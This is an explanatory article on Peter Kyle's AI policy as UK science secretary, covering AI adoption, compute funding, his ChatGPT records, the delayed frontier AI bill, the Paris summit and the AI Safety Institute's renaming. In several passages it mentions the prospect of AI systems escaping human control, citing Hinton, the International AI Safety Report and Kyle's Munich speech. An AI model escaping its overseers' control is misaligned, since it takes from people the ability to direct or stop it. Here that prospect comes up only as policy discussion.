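# Peter Kyle's AI policy and the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute

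## Who Peter Kyle is and what he did to promote AI

Peter Kyle is a British Labour politician who ran the UK government's policy on artificial intelligence from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025, as Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology under the prime minister Keir Starmer. He wanted businesses and public services to use far more AI, and this push went ahead quickly. He also promised a law to make safety testing compulsory for the most powerful models, but no bill appeared while he held the post. In February 2025 he changed the name of the government's testing body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He also signed agreements with AI companies and spent much of his term in a dispute with the creative industries about copyright.

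Kyle, born in 1970, went back to secondary school at 25 before going to university, and later earned a doctorate in community development. He worked for the charity Children on the Edge in eastern Europe and the Balkans, and in 2006 became a Cabinet Office adviser on social exclusion. He became MP for Hove in 2015. Starmer made him shadow science secretary in September 2023, science secretary after the 2024 election, and business and trade secretary on 5 September 2025. He left the cabinet on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. Le Duc (2026), in *Hove MP leaves cabinet as Burnham becomes Prime Minister*, reported Kyle's statement that he was stepping down, but also quoted the Press Association as saying that Burnham had "purged the cabinet of loyalists", so it seems more likely that he was dismissed.

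Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Kyle's department, DSIT, in February 2023. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* describes its remit as both speeding up innovation and making sure that new technologies were safe, so the same minister was responsible for promoting AI and guarding against its risks. Burnham abolished DSIT on the day Kyle left the government and gave science and innovation to an enlarged business department.

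The safety half of that remit mostly concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Sunak's government set up the Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, to examine these models before the public could use them. The testing was voluntary and not backed by law. Companies gave the Institute's researchers early access to their models, and the researchers reported any safety problems they found. Each company then decided what to do, since the Institute could not demand a model or hold back a release. Kyle praised Sunak for founding the Institute and told committees of both Houses that he would put the testing into law.

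### The case for adoption

In making the case for AI, Kyle largely argued that government can influence who gains from technology, an ability he called "agency". According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), he told MPs on 3 December that there was "nothing inevitable" about technology bringing growth or better services, and that he meant to use the government's agency so that people from every background and region would benefit.

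A month earlier, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Lord Strasburger had asked Kyle how seriously he took the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Kyle answered that the potential dangers "have to be taken very seriously" and that the government had agency there too.

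Kyle's emphasis was different on 3 September 2025, two days before he left DSIT. In *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, Kyle (2025) told a business audience in the City of London that AI was going to happen in every country, and that the question was whether to use "all the power and agency we have" to shape it. He gave the example of Soviet engineers in the Cold War, who were ordered to copy an American microchip exactly and fell behind because they had no research base of their own to keep up with the next one. Without a domestic AI industry, he argued, Britain would likewise be "beholden to others". He did not mention the Institute or loss of control. The audience explains part of the difference, since a peer had asked him about Hinton and nobody at the Mansion House had. Still, in his last full statement of what the government should use its power over AI for, he focused mainly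 on economic competition.

He expected the growth to come from ordinary firms as well as AI companies. He told the Commons committee that British businesses were adopting digital technology far more slowly than American ones, that the problem was worst among smaller companies, and that he had stopped some inherited funding programmes while he looked for a more assertive way to change this. For public services, he gave a personal example. Huddersfield hospital's radiography department uses AI to detect early signs of lung cancer, and Kyle told the Lords committee that if his mother had been scanned there, "I truly believe that she would be alive today." His belief is weak evidence of how many lives such systems save, but it does explain why he talked about slow adoption as a harm in its own right.

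Kyle also believed that people would not use AI, or let the state use their data, unless they thought it was safe. While preparing for office, he had asked Lord Sainsbury, a former science minister, about genetically modified crops, and concluded that the government had lost the public argument and that British science was still suffering as a result. His reasoning works well for privacy breaches and biased decisions, which the public notices and resents, but less well for dangers in a frontier model that nobody outside the developer has seen yet. For those, the government depended on the Institute and on the companies' goodwill.

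### Digital government, data centres and regulators

Kyle began by moving three units into DSIT in the summer of 2024: the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the civil service. He and two other ministers then froze non-critical digital projects above £1 million across government until each had passed a central check. In January 2025 he published a blueprint for digital government that merged the units under the Government Digital Service name. Starmer said in March 2025 that digital technology could help to achieve £45 billion in efficiency savings.

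The early products were more modest. In November 2024 DSIT opened a chatbot on GOV.UK to 15,000 businesses, and it was also leading a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with up to 20,000 civil servants. Kyle told MPs that officials had first advised him to keep well away from the chatbot, but that he had insisted on launching it himself. At one point it replied in French. He told the Lords that it was "in itself an innovation" for a minister to release a service he knew would make mistakes.

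In September 2024 Kyle gave data centres the status of critical national infrastructure, which he said meant treating them as seriously as water and electricity. Planning changes let ministers step in when local applications stalled. Because data centres use so much power, the government also set up an AI Energy Council, chaired by Kyle and Ed Miliband, the energy secretary. It first brought energy and technology companies together in April 2025. Kyle cited private investment as proof that the approach was working. Of the £63 billion that companies committed at an investment summit in October 2024, £24.3 billion related directly to AI. Kit Malthouse, a former Conservative minister, asked him for a list of the projects behind that figure, saying that such announcements very often never quite turn into anything.

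Kyle kept the sector-led approach he had inherited, under which there is no general AI regulator and existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields. The Institute would look at frontier models before release. Once a product was in use, the regulator for that sector was responsible for it, and Kyle had told all the regulators to assess how AI would affect their sectors. His reason was that AI has too many uses. He told MPs that a law listing them all would get bogged down, and he said a single watchdog inside government, which Baroness Young had suggested to him in the Lords, would face an enormous burden. She replied that she meant a body to set standards, not one to approve every use.

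Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, pointed to a more awkward gap between regulators. In health care, the medicines regulator oversees the development of an AI device, while the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital that uses it. AI systems change after release, and their harms grow with their use, so Gardner asked who monitors them when one regulator hands over to the other. The committee's chair suggested that Kyle answer in writing.

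Kyle's additions to the system he inherited were mostly meant to help companies. In October 2024 he launched the Regulatory Innovation Office, which works to get new products approved faster. He also wanted regulators to take on some of the work of compliance so that inventors did not give up and go abroad. At the Mansion House he announced up to £2.7 million to help five regulators use AI and regulate it. That is about half a million pounds each, which is very little for bodies that were supposed to do most of the regulating once AI was in use.

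In the same speech, Kyle announced a roadmap and an £11 million fund for AI assurance, which means independently checking that an AI system is secure and does what its maker claims. He thought the industry could be worth up to £18.8 billion to the economy. He believed assurance could serve both safety and growth, since customers buy what they trust and the checking creates jobs. But assurance firms cannot force a reluctant developer to submit to a check, so this works only where customers can insist on one.

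### Compute, cut and restored

Compute, the hardware and processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, is the best test of Kyle's programme because he first cancelled a great deal of it and then helped to bring it back. In 2023 the Conservatives had promised £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of publicly funded computers for researchers. At the start of August 2024 DSIT shelved both commitments, worth £1.3 billion in total. It kept £300 million for the research network, which The Herald reported was already in place.

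DSIT said the previous government had announced the money but never put it in the department's budget. Kyle was still angry about this in November, when he told the Lords committee that nobody had shown him "a single piece of paper" confirming the funding. He said he had not cut anything, "because the programme did not exist in the first place". He said his options were to take the money from other parts of his budget, carry on with the "smoke and mirrors", or try to find more.

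The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* quoted the businessman Chris van der Kuyl, who called the decision "idiotic", and the trade body techUK, which wanted new proposals quickly. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. Critics in Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) compared the cancellation to Sunak's decision to cut short the HS2 high-speed railway. Andrew Griffith, Kyle's Conservative opposite number, disputed the accounting, saying that when the election was called, officials had been expecting DSIT to underspend that year.

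Griffith's point is weaker than it sounds. Spare money in one year's budget is not an £800 million allocation for a project that takes several years, so it doesn't refute Kyle's description of the accounts. But that description only explains why the money was missing in July 2024. Kyle's own list of options shows that the government could choose whether to look for the money, and it later found it.

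In July 2024 Kyle asked Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to organise the Bletchley summit and chaired the government's high-risk research agency, to work out what the country needed. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government adopted its target of expanding the AI Research Resource at least twenty-fold by 2030. In June 2025 Starmer announced an extra £1 billion for AI compute, and days later the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, revived the cancelled Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. In the government's press release, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, Kyle linked the project to Scotland's part in the industrial revolution, but the release did not mention the cancellation. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with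 750m funding pledge* (2025) noted that the cancellation had come only ten months earlier.

Kyle had promised the Lords that his replacement plans would be "fully costed, fully funded". On paper he kept his word, as the new commitments came to more than the £1.3 billion he had shelved. His target of a twenty-fold increase in computing capacity covers the public research network and leaves out private data centres, although at the Mansion House he spoke of raising "our compute capacity 20-fold", which sounds like the whole country's.

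Delivery has been slow. Builders broke ground in June 2026, according to *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. The new system should be about fifty times as powerful as ARCHER2, the national machine it replaces. The computer alone will have 24 megawatts of power available, about fourteen times Edinburgh Airport's average use, which helps explain why an energy council seemed necessary. EPCC reported in its autumn newsletter (2026) that the search for a supplier had started only at the end of July 2026. It expected a winner in early 2027 and the start of service in the first quarter of 2028.

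Meanwhile UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds research, decided to close ARCHER2 more than twelve months before its successor arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, called that decision inexplicable and the country's slowness "disappointing", though he added that the wait had given scientists time to adapt their software to the new kind of machine. Kyle's cancellation accounts for about ten months of the delay. Another thirteen months passed between the revival and the launch of procurement, so at least as much of the delay came after he had reversed his decision.

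### The ChatGPT records

Kyle used AI himself. In January 2025 he told the website PoliticsHome that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was a "very good tutor" for subjects he struggled to understand. The magazine New Scientist then asked DSIT for his entire chat history under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that a public body holds.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused at first. In its *Response* (2025) of 11 February, it said that the history mixed private conversations with ministerial ones, and that separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It accepted that the ministerial part was the department's information, and suggested narrower wording for a request it could answer. New Scientist used that wording, and on 11 March DSIT published the *Response* with the questions and answers in full.

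Kyle had asked ChatGPT seven questions. He asked which podcasts he should appear on as science secretary, and which of those had the most listeners. He wanted an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background and a short explanation of "quantum", and he asked twice what digital inclusion meant. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI, a problem he had described to MPs in December. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, missing skills and a lack of government support.

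The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* emphasized that exchange, but one general question out of seven is weak support for the headline. A government spokesperson said the tool did not replace the advice Kyle routinely received from officials, and nothing in the records shows him basing a decision on a chatbot's answer.

The disclosure mattered more for its legal implications than for what Kyle had typed. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explained that ministers' search histories had stayed private because a search was held not to produce new information. A chatbot writes an answer, and DSIT had now treated such answers as official records when the conversation concerned the minister's job. Irish lawyers soon suggested, in the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025), that Ireland's law might also cover such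 material. But a freedom of information request can only obtain records that have been kept. Thousands of civil servants were using Redbox, a chatbot the government had built for its staff, and departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of the prompts. In *UK Government use of AI* (2025), Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found it surprising that the government could not retrieve them.

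## The promised law on frontier AI and why it was delayed

Under the voluntary system Kyle inherited, companies that had promised to let the Institute test their frontier models could refuse without breaking the law. Kyle wanted to make this a legal duty. To work, such a duty has to specify which companies it covers, what they must hand over and when, and what the state can do if they refuse, such as fining them or blocking a release.

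The companies had made their promises at two international summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies said they would publish plans for handling severe risks, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Labour's plan went in a direction that the previous Conservative government was at least considering. Computer Weekly reported that in February 2024 Sunak's government set out its "initial thinking" on binding requirements for the companies building the most powerful systems, and accepted that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk".

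### What Labour promised

In opposition, Kyle favoured lighter rules for most AI in October 2023, so a firm that buys an AI tool to sort its invoices would have fewer rules to follow. In November he called for stricter rules for frontier developers, the few companies building the most powerful models. The two positions were consistent because they concerned different companies, and he kept to this division in office.

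In February 2024 Kyle told the BBC programme Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one, and would make developers share the results of their safety tests with the government. He later proposed a stronger duty, to give the government access to the models. With that access, the government could run its own tests instead of trusting companies to have run the right ones.

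Labour's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, was more cautious. The King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

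The list did include a bill on cyber security. Kyle told the Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had received a classified briefing on his first day in office, and within a couple of days had asked the Leader of the House for a bill. He wanted it to cover more of the companies that run other organisations' computer systems, and to let ministers change the rules as threats changed. So a minister who had seen an urgent danger could quickly get a bill into the legislative programme, but Kyle did not get one for frontier AI, although Labour had promised such a law in its manifesto.

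### What the bill would have contained

Kyle told the same committee on 5 November 2024 that his AI legislation would turn the voluntary code into law, so that there would be "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing". It would also take the Institute out of his department and make it an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Four weeks later, he told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this change would stop any minister, "including me", from playing games with the Institute.

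Kyle assured MPs that he was not changing the code, only giving it legal force. He said he was repeating the point because it was very important to the industry, which might be listening. His department later corrected the transcript to say that by "the voluntary code" he meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. If those included the ones made in Seoul, the change would have been much bigger than he made it sound. A company that had promised not to release a model above its own risk limit would have broken the law by releasing one. Kyle talked only about testing, so it is hard to know whether he intended this.

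He was also vague about enforcement. Lord Strasburger, who had asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, also asked whether the Institute would "have teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle replied that he was putting the Institute on a statutory footing, that he had told regulators to study AI's effects, and that countries had to work together. He did not say whether anyone could stop the release of an unsafe model. As he described it, the bill would have prevented a company from hiding a model from the Institute, but perhaps not from releasing it after the Institute found something alarming.

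### How the dates slipped

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that people had originally expected the bill at the end of 2024. On 3 December Kyle told MPs that "the time has come" to legislate, but gave no date.

On 10 January 2025 the Commons committee published the government's reply to its earlier report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models. They still planned to put the Institute on a statutory footing, but now said the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. This was softer than the "compulsion" Kyle had described to the Lords two months before, but the same document also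 promised binding rules, so it is unclear how much had changed.

Another law firm, Burges Salmon, inferred from the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published three days later, that the consultation would come in spring 2025, but it did not. On 29 April Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" and would consult later in the year, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament.

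In June Kyle changed his plan to a wider bill covering copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor, which cited a Guardian report that quoted him. The bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, which sources thought might open with a King's Speech in May 2026. Kyle left DSIT in September without publishing the consultation. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records that on 17 November, ten weeks into the term of Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes was still asking when it would appear.

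### Testing the explanations

Ministers mainly said the delay was to get the proposals right. Vallance said in April that the government was refining them so that they would be "proportionate and incentivise investment and innovation". The explanation that received the most attention, that Britain was waiting to see what Donald Trump's administration wanted, came from anonymous sources. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources for the delay to at least summer 2025, and reported that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might discourage American technology companies from investing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that fear of a backlash from Washington had repeatedly held up the bill.

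TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* and Lewis Silkin both credited the Guardian for the story, so several articles that appear to confirm one another rest on the same few conversations. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* added that Britain might be hoping to avoid American tariffs, but it was summarising media explanations and had no inside account of its own.

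The timing supports the American explanation better for the delay in 2025 than for the delay in 2024. Kyle promised the Lords compulsory testing on the day Americans voted Trump back into office, and made the same promise to MPs four weeks later, after Trump had won. The January reply came ten days before the inauguration. In February, Vice-President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration, and reports of the delay followed that month. However, ministers had not consulted on the bill by the end of 2024, so they would probably have missed that first date whoever had won the election.

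Fear of losing investment is the only reported motive that also appears in a minister's own words. But it does not fit well with Kyle's description of the bill. If the bill only wrote into law what companies already did, it should have burdened them very little. Perhaps the companies were more worried about later changes, since a future government can tighten a legal duty more easily than it can create one. They may also have wanted to keep the option of refusing.

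The copyright dispute with the creative industries helps explain why the bill was later delayed by at least another year, because a short bill about a handful of AI developers now depended on settling it. The dispute cannot explain the first missed dates, because the end of 2024 and the spring consultation had both passed by June 2025.

Another possible reason for the delay is how quickly the technology changes. City AM described the original bill as requiring companies to submit large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for testing. By 2026 ministers were more concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks and take actions on their own. A law that defined its subject too narrowly in 2024 might have needed rewriting within two years. But Kyle's cyber security bill already dealt with this problem, since it would let ministers update the rules without passing a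 new Act each time. The pace of change was therefore a good reason to write the AI bill flexibly, but a much weaker reason not to introduce it.

The best argument for waiting was that Britain had limited power over the companies. Most frontier developers are American, and the Institute's work depended on their cooperation. If a British law had annoyed both them and the White House, the Institute could have lost its early access to models and gained nothing in return. Waiting also gave the government time to learn what other countries would accept.

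Kyle himself had made the main argument against waiting in December 2024, when he told MPs that once people understood how powerful the coming systems were, nobody could "go on TV and justify" leaving them to a voluntary code among the companies. If he was right about the technology, both the danger and the companies' ability to resist a law would grow during the delay. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee, also raised concerns about the delay, and TechRepublic reported that she referred to comments by Vance and Elon Musk.

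Of the proposed explanations, a mixture of American pressure and worry about investment best fits the events of early 2025. The two are hard to separate because the investors ministers feared losing were largely American. There is little evidence that Washington asked for a delay, and British ministers may simply have guessed what the new administration would dislike.

### What happened in 2026

The new session of Parliament began in 2026 without the comprehensive bill. By September, Burnham was prime minister and the government was still following the sector-led approach. A spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 23 September Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade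 Committee. In the letter, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This committed the government to nothing. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

Parliament was becoming less patient. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused". It found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, although those organisations were often less able to prevent harm. Byrne's committee opened an inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to its announcement, *House of Commons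 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

The government's answer was to add AI to the cyber security bill that Kyle had requested in his first days. The bill reached Parliament in November 2025, two months after he left DSIT, and was in the House of Lords by the following autumn. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services from AI cyber attacks and loss of control. He suggested that it might cover the reporting of near misses, so that organisations could learn from one another.

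A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that it was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation, which is made under an existing Act and doesn't need a new bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, was more critical, writing that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two accounts are compatible, because Telecompaper reported the government's purpose and Smith described how far the power could reach. How ministers would use it depends largely on rules they have yet to write.

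Kyle wanted a duty that would apply to every frontier developer before each release, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The clause would instead give the government a power that ministers could choose not to use, and its stated purpose is to learn from cyber security incidents. A company could therefore release a model without first showing it to the Institute, unless later rules required otherwise. If Smith is right about the clause's breadth, though, ministers might be able to inspect companies in ways that Kyle never mentioned. The government's stated aim for the amendment also doesn't include making the Institute independent of ministers, which was the second half of Kyle's plan.

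Byrne's committee wanted considerably more. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and listed ten gaps in how Britain deals with the dangers of AI. The report found no statutory power to get access to models, a gap Kyle had promised to close two years earlier. It also found no power to stop a dangerous system, no compulsory incident reporting and no protection for whistleblowers. Kyle's bill, as he described it, would have left most of the ten gaps open.

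On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, appeared on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, the programme on which Kyle had promised a statutory code in 2024, and rejected a new law on frontier AI. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he thought that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive, that no country could manage such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

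His rejection of compulsory testing is consistent with the October clause, since ministers can hold a power in reserve without confronting anybody. It is much harder to reconcile with Labour's manifesto. His claim about acting alone has some force, because the European Union, which has an AI law, offers companies a far larger market. Byrne responded that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company that already lets the Institute test its models seems unlikely to give up British customers over a new law, unless that law demanded much more than testing.

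Losing the Institute's early access is a more realistic worry. Constantin noted a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could lead American companies to withdraw that access. But it was already uncertain without a law. In his October statement, Narayan said ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" it, and he presented the Institute's testing of Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a success.

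## The Paris summit and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

In early 2025, while his bill on frontier AI was being delayed, Kyle changed how the government described the dangers of AI. On 29 January he sent Parliament an international scientific report on AI safety that Britain had commissioned. On 11 February Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Three days later Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department's press release quoted him as saying that the institute's work would not change.

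### The safety report and DeepSeek

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where 30 countries agreed to support it. In a covering letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that 100 experts had worked on it under Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and that staff at the Institute had run its secretariat. The experts described the state of the science and left it to governments to make recommendations.

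The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It counted both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, since neither requires anyone to intend harm. The report found broad agreement that the systems of the time could not escape human control, but wide disagreement about how likely this was within the next several years. Kyle did not discuss these findings in his letter. He stressed that people could only enjoy AI's benefits safely if the risks were managed, his usual argument for safety as a condition of adoption.

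In the same month, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's app store. According to Walters, Maitlis and Goodall, in *DeepSeek*, it reportedly matched one of OpenAI's best models at a small fraction of the cost, and the news wiped about $600 billion off the value of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Anyone could download and modify the model.

Kyle told the podcast The News Agents that what was coming out of DeepSeek was "fantastic" and that Britain had everything it needed to do the same. He also warned that the model had censorship built into it and said he did not plan to put the app on his own phone. He said other people should "make their own choices" because the government had not had time to understand it fully, but added that this was also a good reason to warn against it.

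His department kept to this position. LBC's *DeepSeek usage a ‘personal choice’ for public, Government says* (2025) reported on 17 February that Italy had banned the app, Taiwan and Australia had barred it from government devices, and South Korea had just paused new downloads. These governments were mostly worried about personal data stored in China rather than what the model itself could do.

### Why Britain refused to sign in Paris

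The Paris summit followed those at Bletchley and Seoul, but the French hosts gave it a much broader subject. The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 countries as signatories, including France, China and India, as well as the European Union and the African Union Commission. Its priorities included wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability. On safety, it praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added no new ones.

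A British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the declaration. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted the spokesperson's objections that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The text supports both complaints, since it never mentions national security and its passage on governance mostly lists other forums where countries can talk.

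Still, the declaration was not binding, so its gaps were a better reason to ask for more than to refuse to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The government was no clearer by July, when Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave a peer the same reasons in almost the same words.

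Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, which also refused to sign. In *Remarks*, his speech to the summit, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. A Downing Street spokesman denied any connection, saying "This isn’t about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

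Some evidence supports the denial. The Law Gazette observed that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons, since Britain found the declaration too vague while Vance was attacking regulation. LBC mentioned reports that the Americans disliked the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain probably did not share that objection, since it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

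But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, an advantage ministers almost certainly saw. Wanting stronger language on security and wanting to please Washington would each have led the government to refuse to sign, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which motive mattered more. The refusal had a drawback whatever the motive. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told the BBC that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

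### What "security" covers

AI safety usually means preventing AI from causing harm, whether through malicious use, careless use or a fault in the system. Security is a narrower term that means protection against people who intend harm, and in computing it also covers protecting systems from attack.

Most of the dangers Kyle listed in Munich fit both "safety" and "security". Someone may use a model to help develop a biological or chemical weapon, break into a computer network or make images of child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also described criminals who used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. In all these cases somebody means to do harm. Bias is different because a recruitment system can rank women below equally good men without anyone intending it.

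Loss of control is hard to classify because a system can escape its operators' control without anyone misusing it, which makes its cause more like that of bias than that of a cyber-attack. Kyle nevertheless counted it as a security risk. Citing Bengio's report, he said that danger might come "from the models themselves". He then said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of mental tasks, "would be catastrophic".

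In effect, Kyle was defining security by how bad the harm could be as well as by who caused it. This is a reasonable way to decide what a small team of scientists should study. A country that loses control of a powerful system may not care much whether an enemy was involved. But this definition implies that bias was excluded because its harms are less severe, and Kyle did not defend that judgement. A biased system that decides benefit claims for millions of people could also do serious harm.

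Kyle's warning about AGI in Munich was stronger than his answer to the Lords three months earlier. He said there were already "glimmers" of AI agents that could act on their own, but not when he expected AGI. He soon toned down the warning. His letter to Onwurah about the renaming, written ten days after the speech, repeated Bengio's point about the models themselves but left out AGI and the word "catastrophic" (Kyle, 2025). His written statement to Parliament on the same day did the same.

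### What the renaming changed

The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess whether frontier models had scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

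In Munich, Kyle also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". The need for this was obvious after DeepSeek's release. The Institute could easily test DeepSeek, because researchers can download an open model and test it without asking the developer.

The public would not see the results, though Kyle said the government would share them with its allies. When a peer asked what risk DeepSeek posed to national security, Vallance (2025), in *National Security*, replied only that the Institute tests advanced systems wherever they come from. DSIT had left people to make a "personal choice" about the app, so they had to make it without the government's findings on the model.

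Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change". He went further in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), saying that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is mostly right. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the work required very sensitive knowledge. But at the launch, Sunak's government also said that the Institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle kept loss of control, the most extreme of these risks, but dropped bias.

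The new team's work on child abuse images overlapped with Kyle's responsibility for online safety. Earlier in February the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images. Kyle said in Munich that the number of AI-generated images reported by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds this material online, had quadrupled in a year.

The planned offence targeted people who had the tools. The Online Safety Act 2023 mostly puts duties on online services, and in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* Kyle told MPs that platforms of any size had to remove illegal content. The Act covered only some chatbots. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, said in November 2024 that it applied to chatbots that searched the web or let users share what they generated with others, and to tools that made pornography. A simpler chatbot that talked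 to one person at a time could fall outside it.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, took the work on sexual images further. In Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*, from March 2026, she told MPs that the government had criminalised creating sexual deepfakes without consent and introduced an offence banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to make people in photographs appear naked.

### The critics and the replies

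The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, was most worried about military uses of frontier AI. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards such uses. She warned that frontier models can themselves endanger national security, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She also warned that superficial checks in the name of security might approve systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

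Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". That answers the charge that the Institute had abandoned its mission, but not Khlaaf's point about independence. Kyle described the Institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with AI companies, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming. But without a law requiring companies to give it access, the Institute could see models before their release only through such partnerships. Khlaaf's argument therefore also supports the compulsory testing that Kyle had promised.

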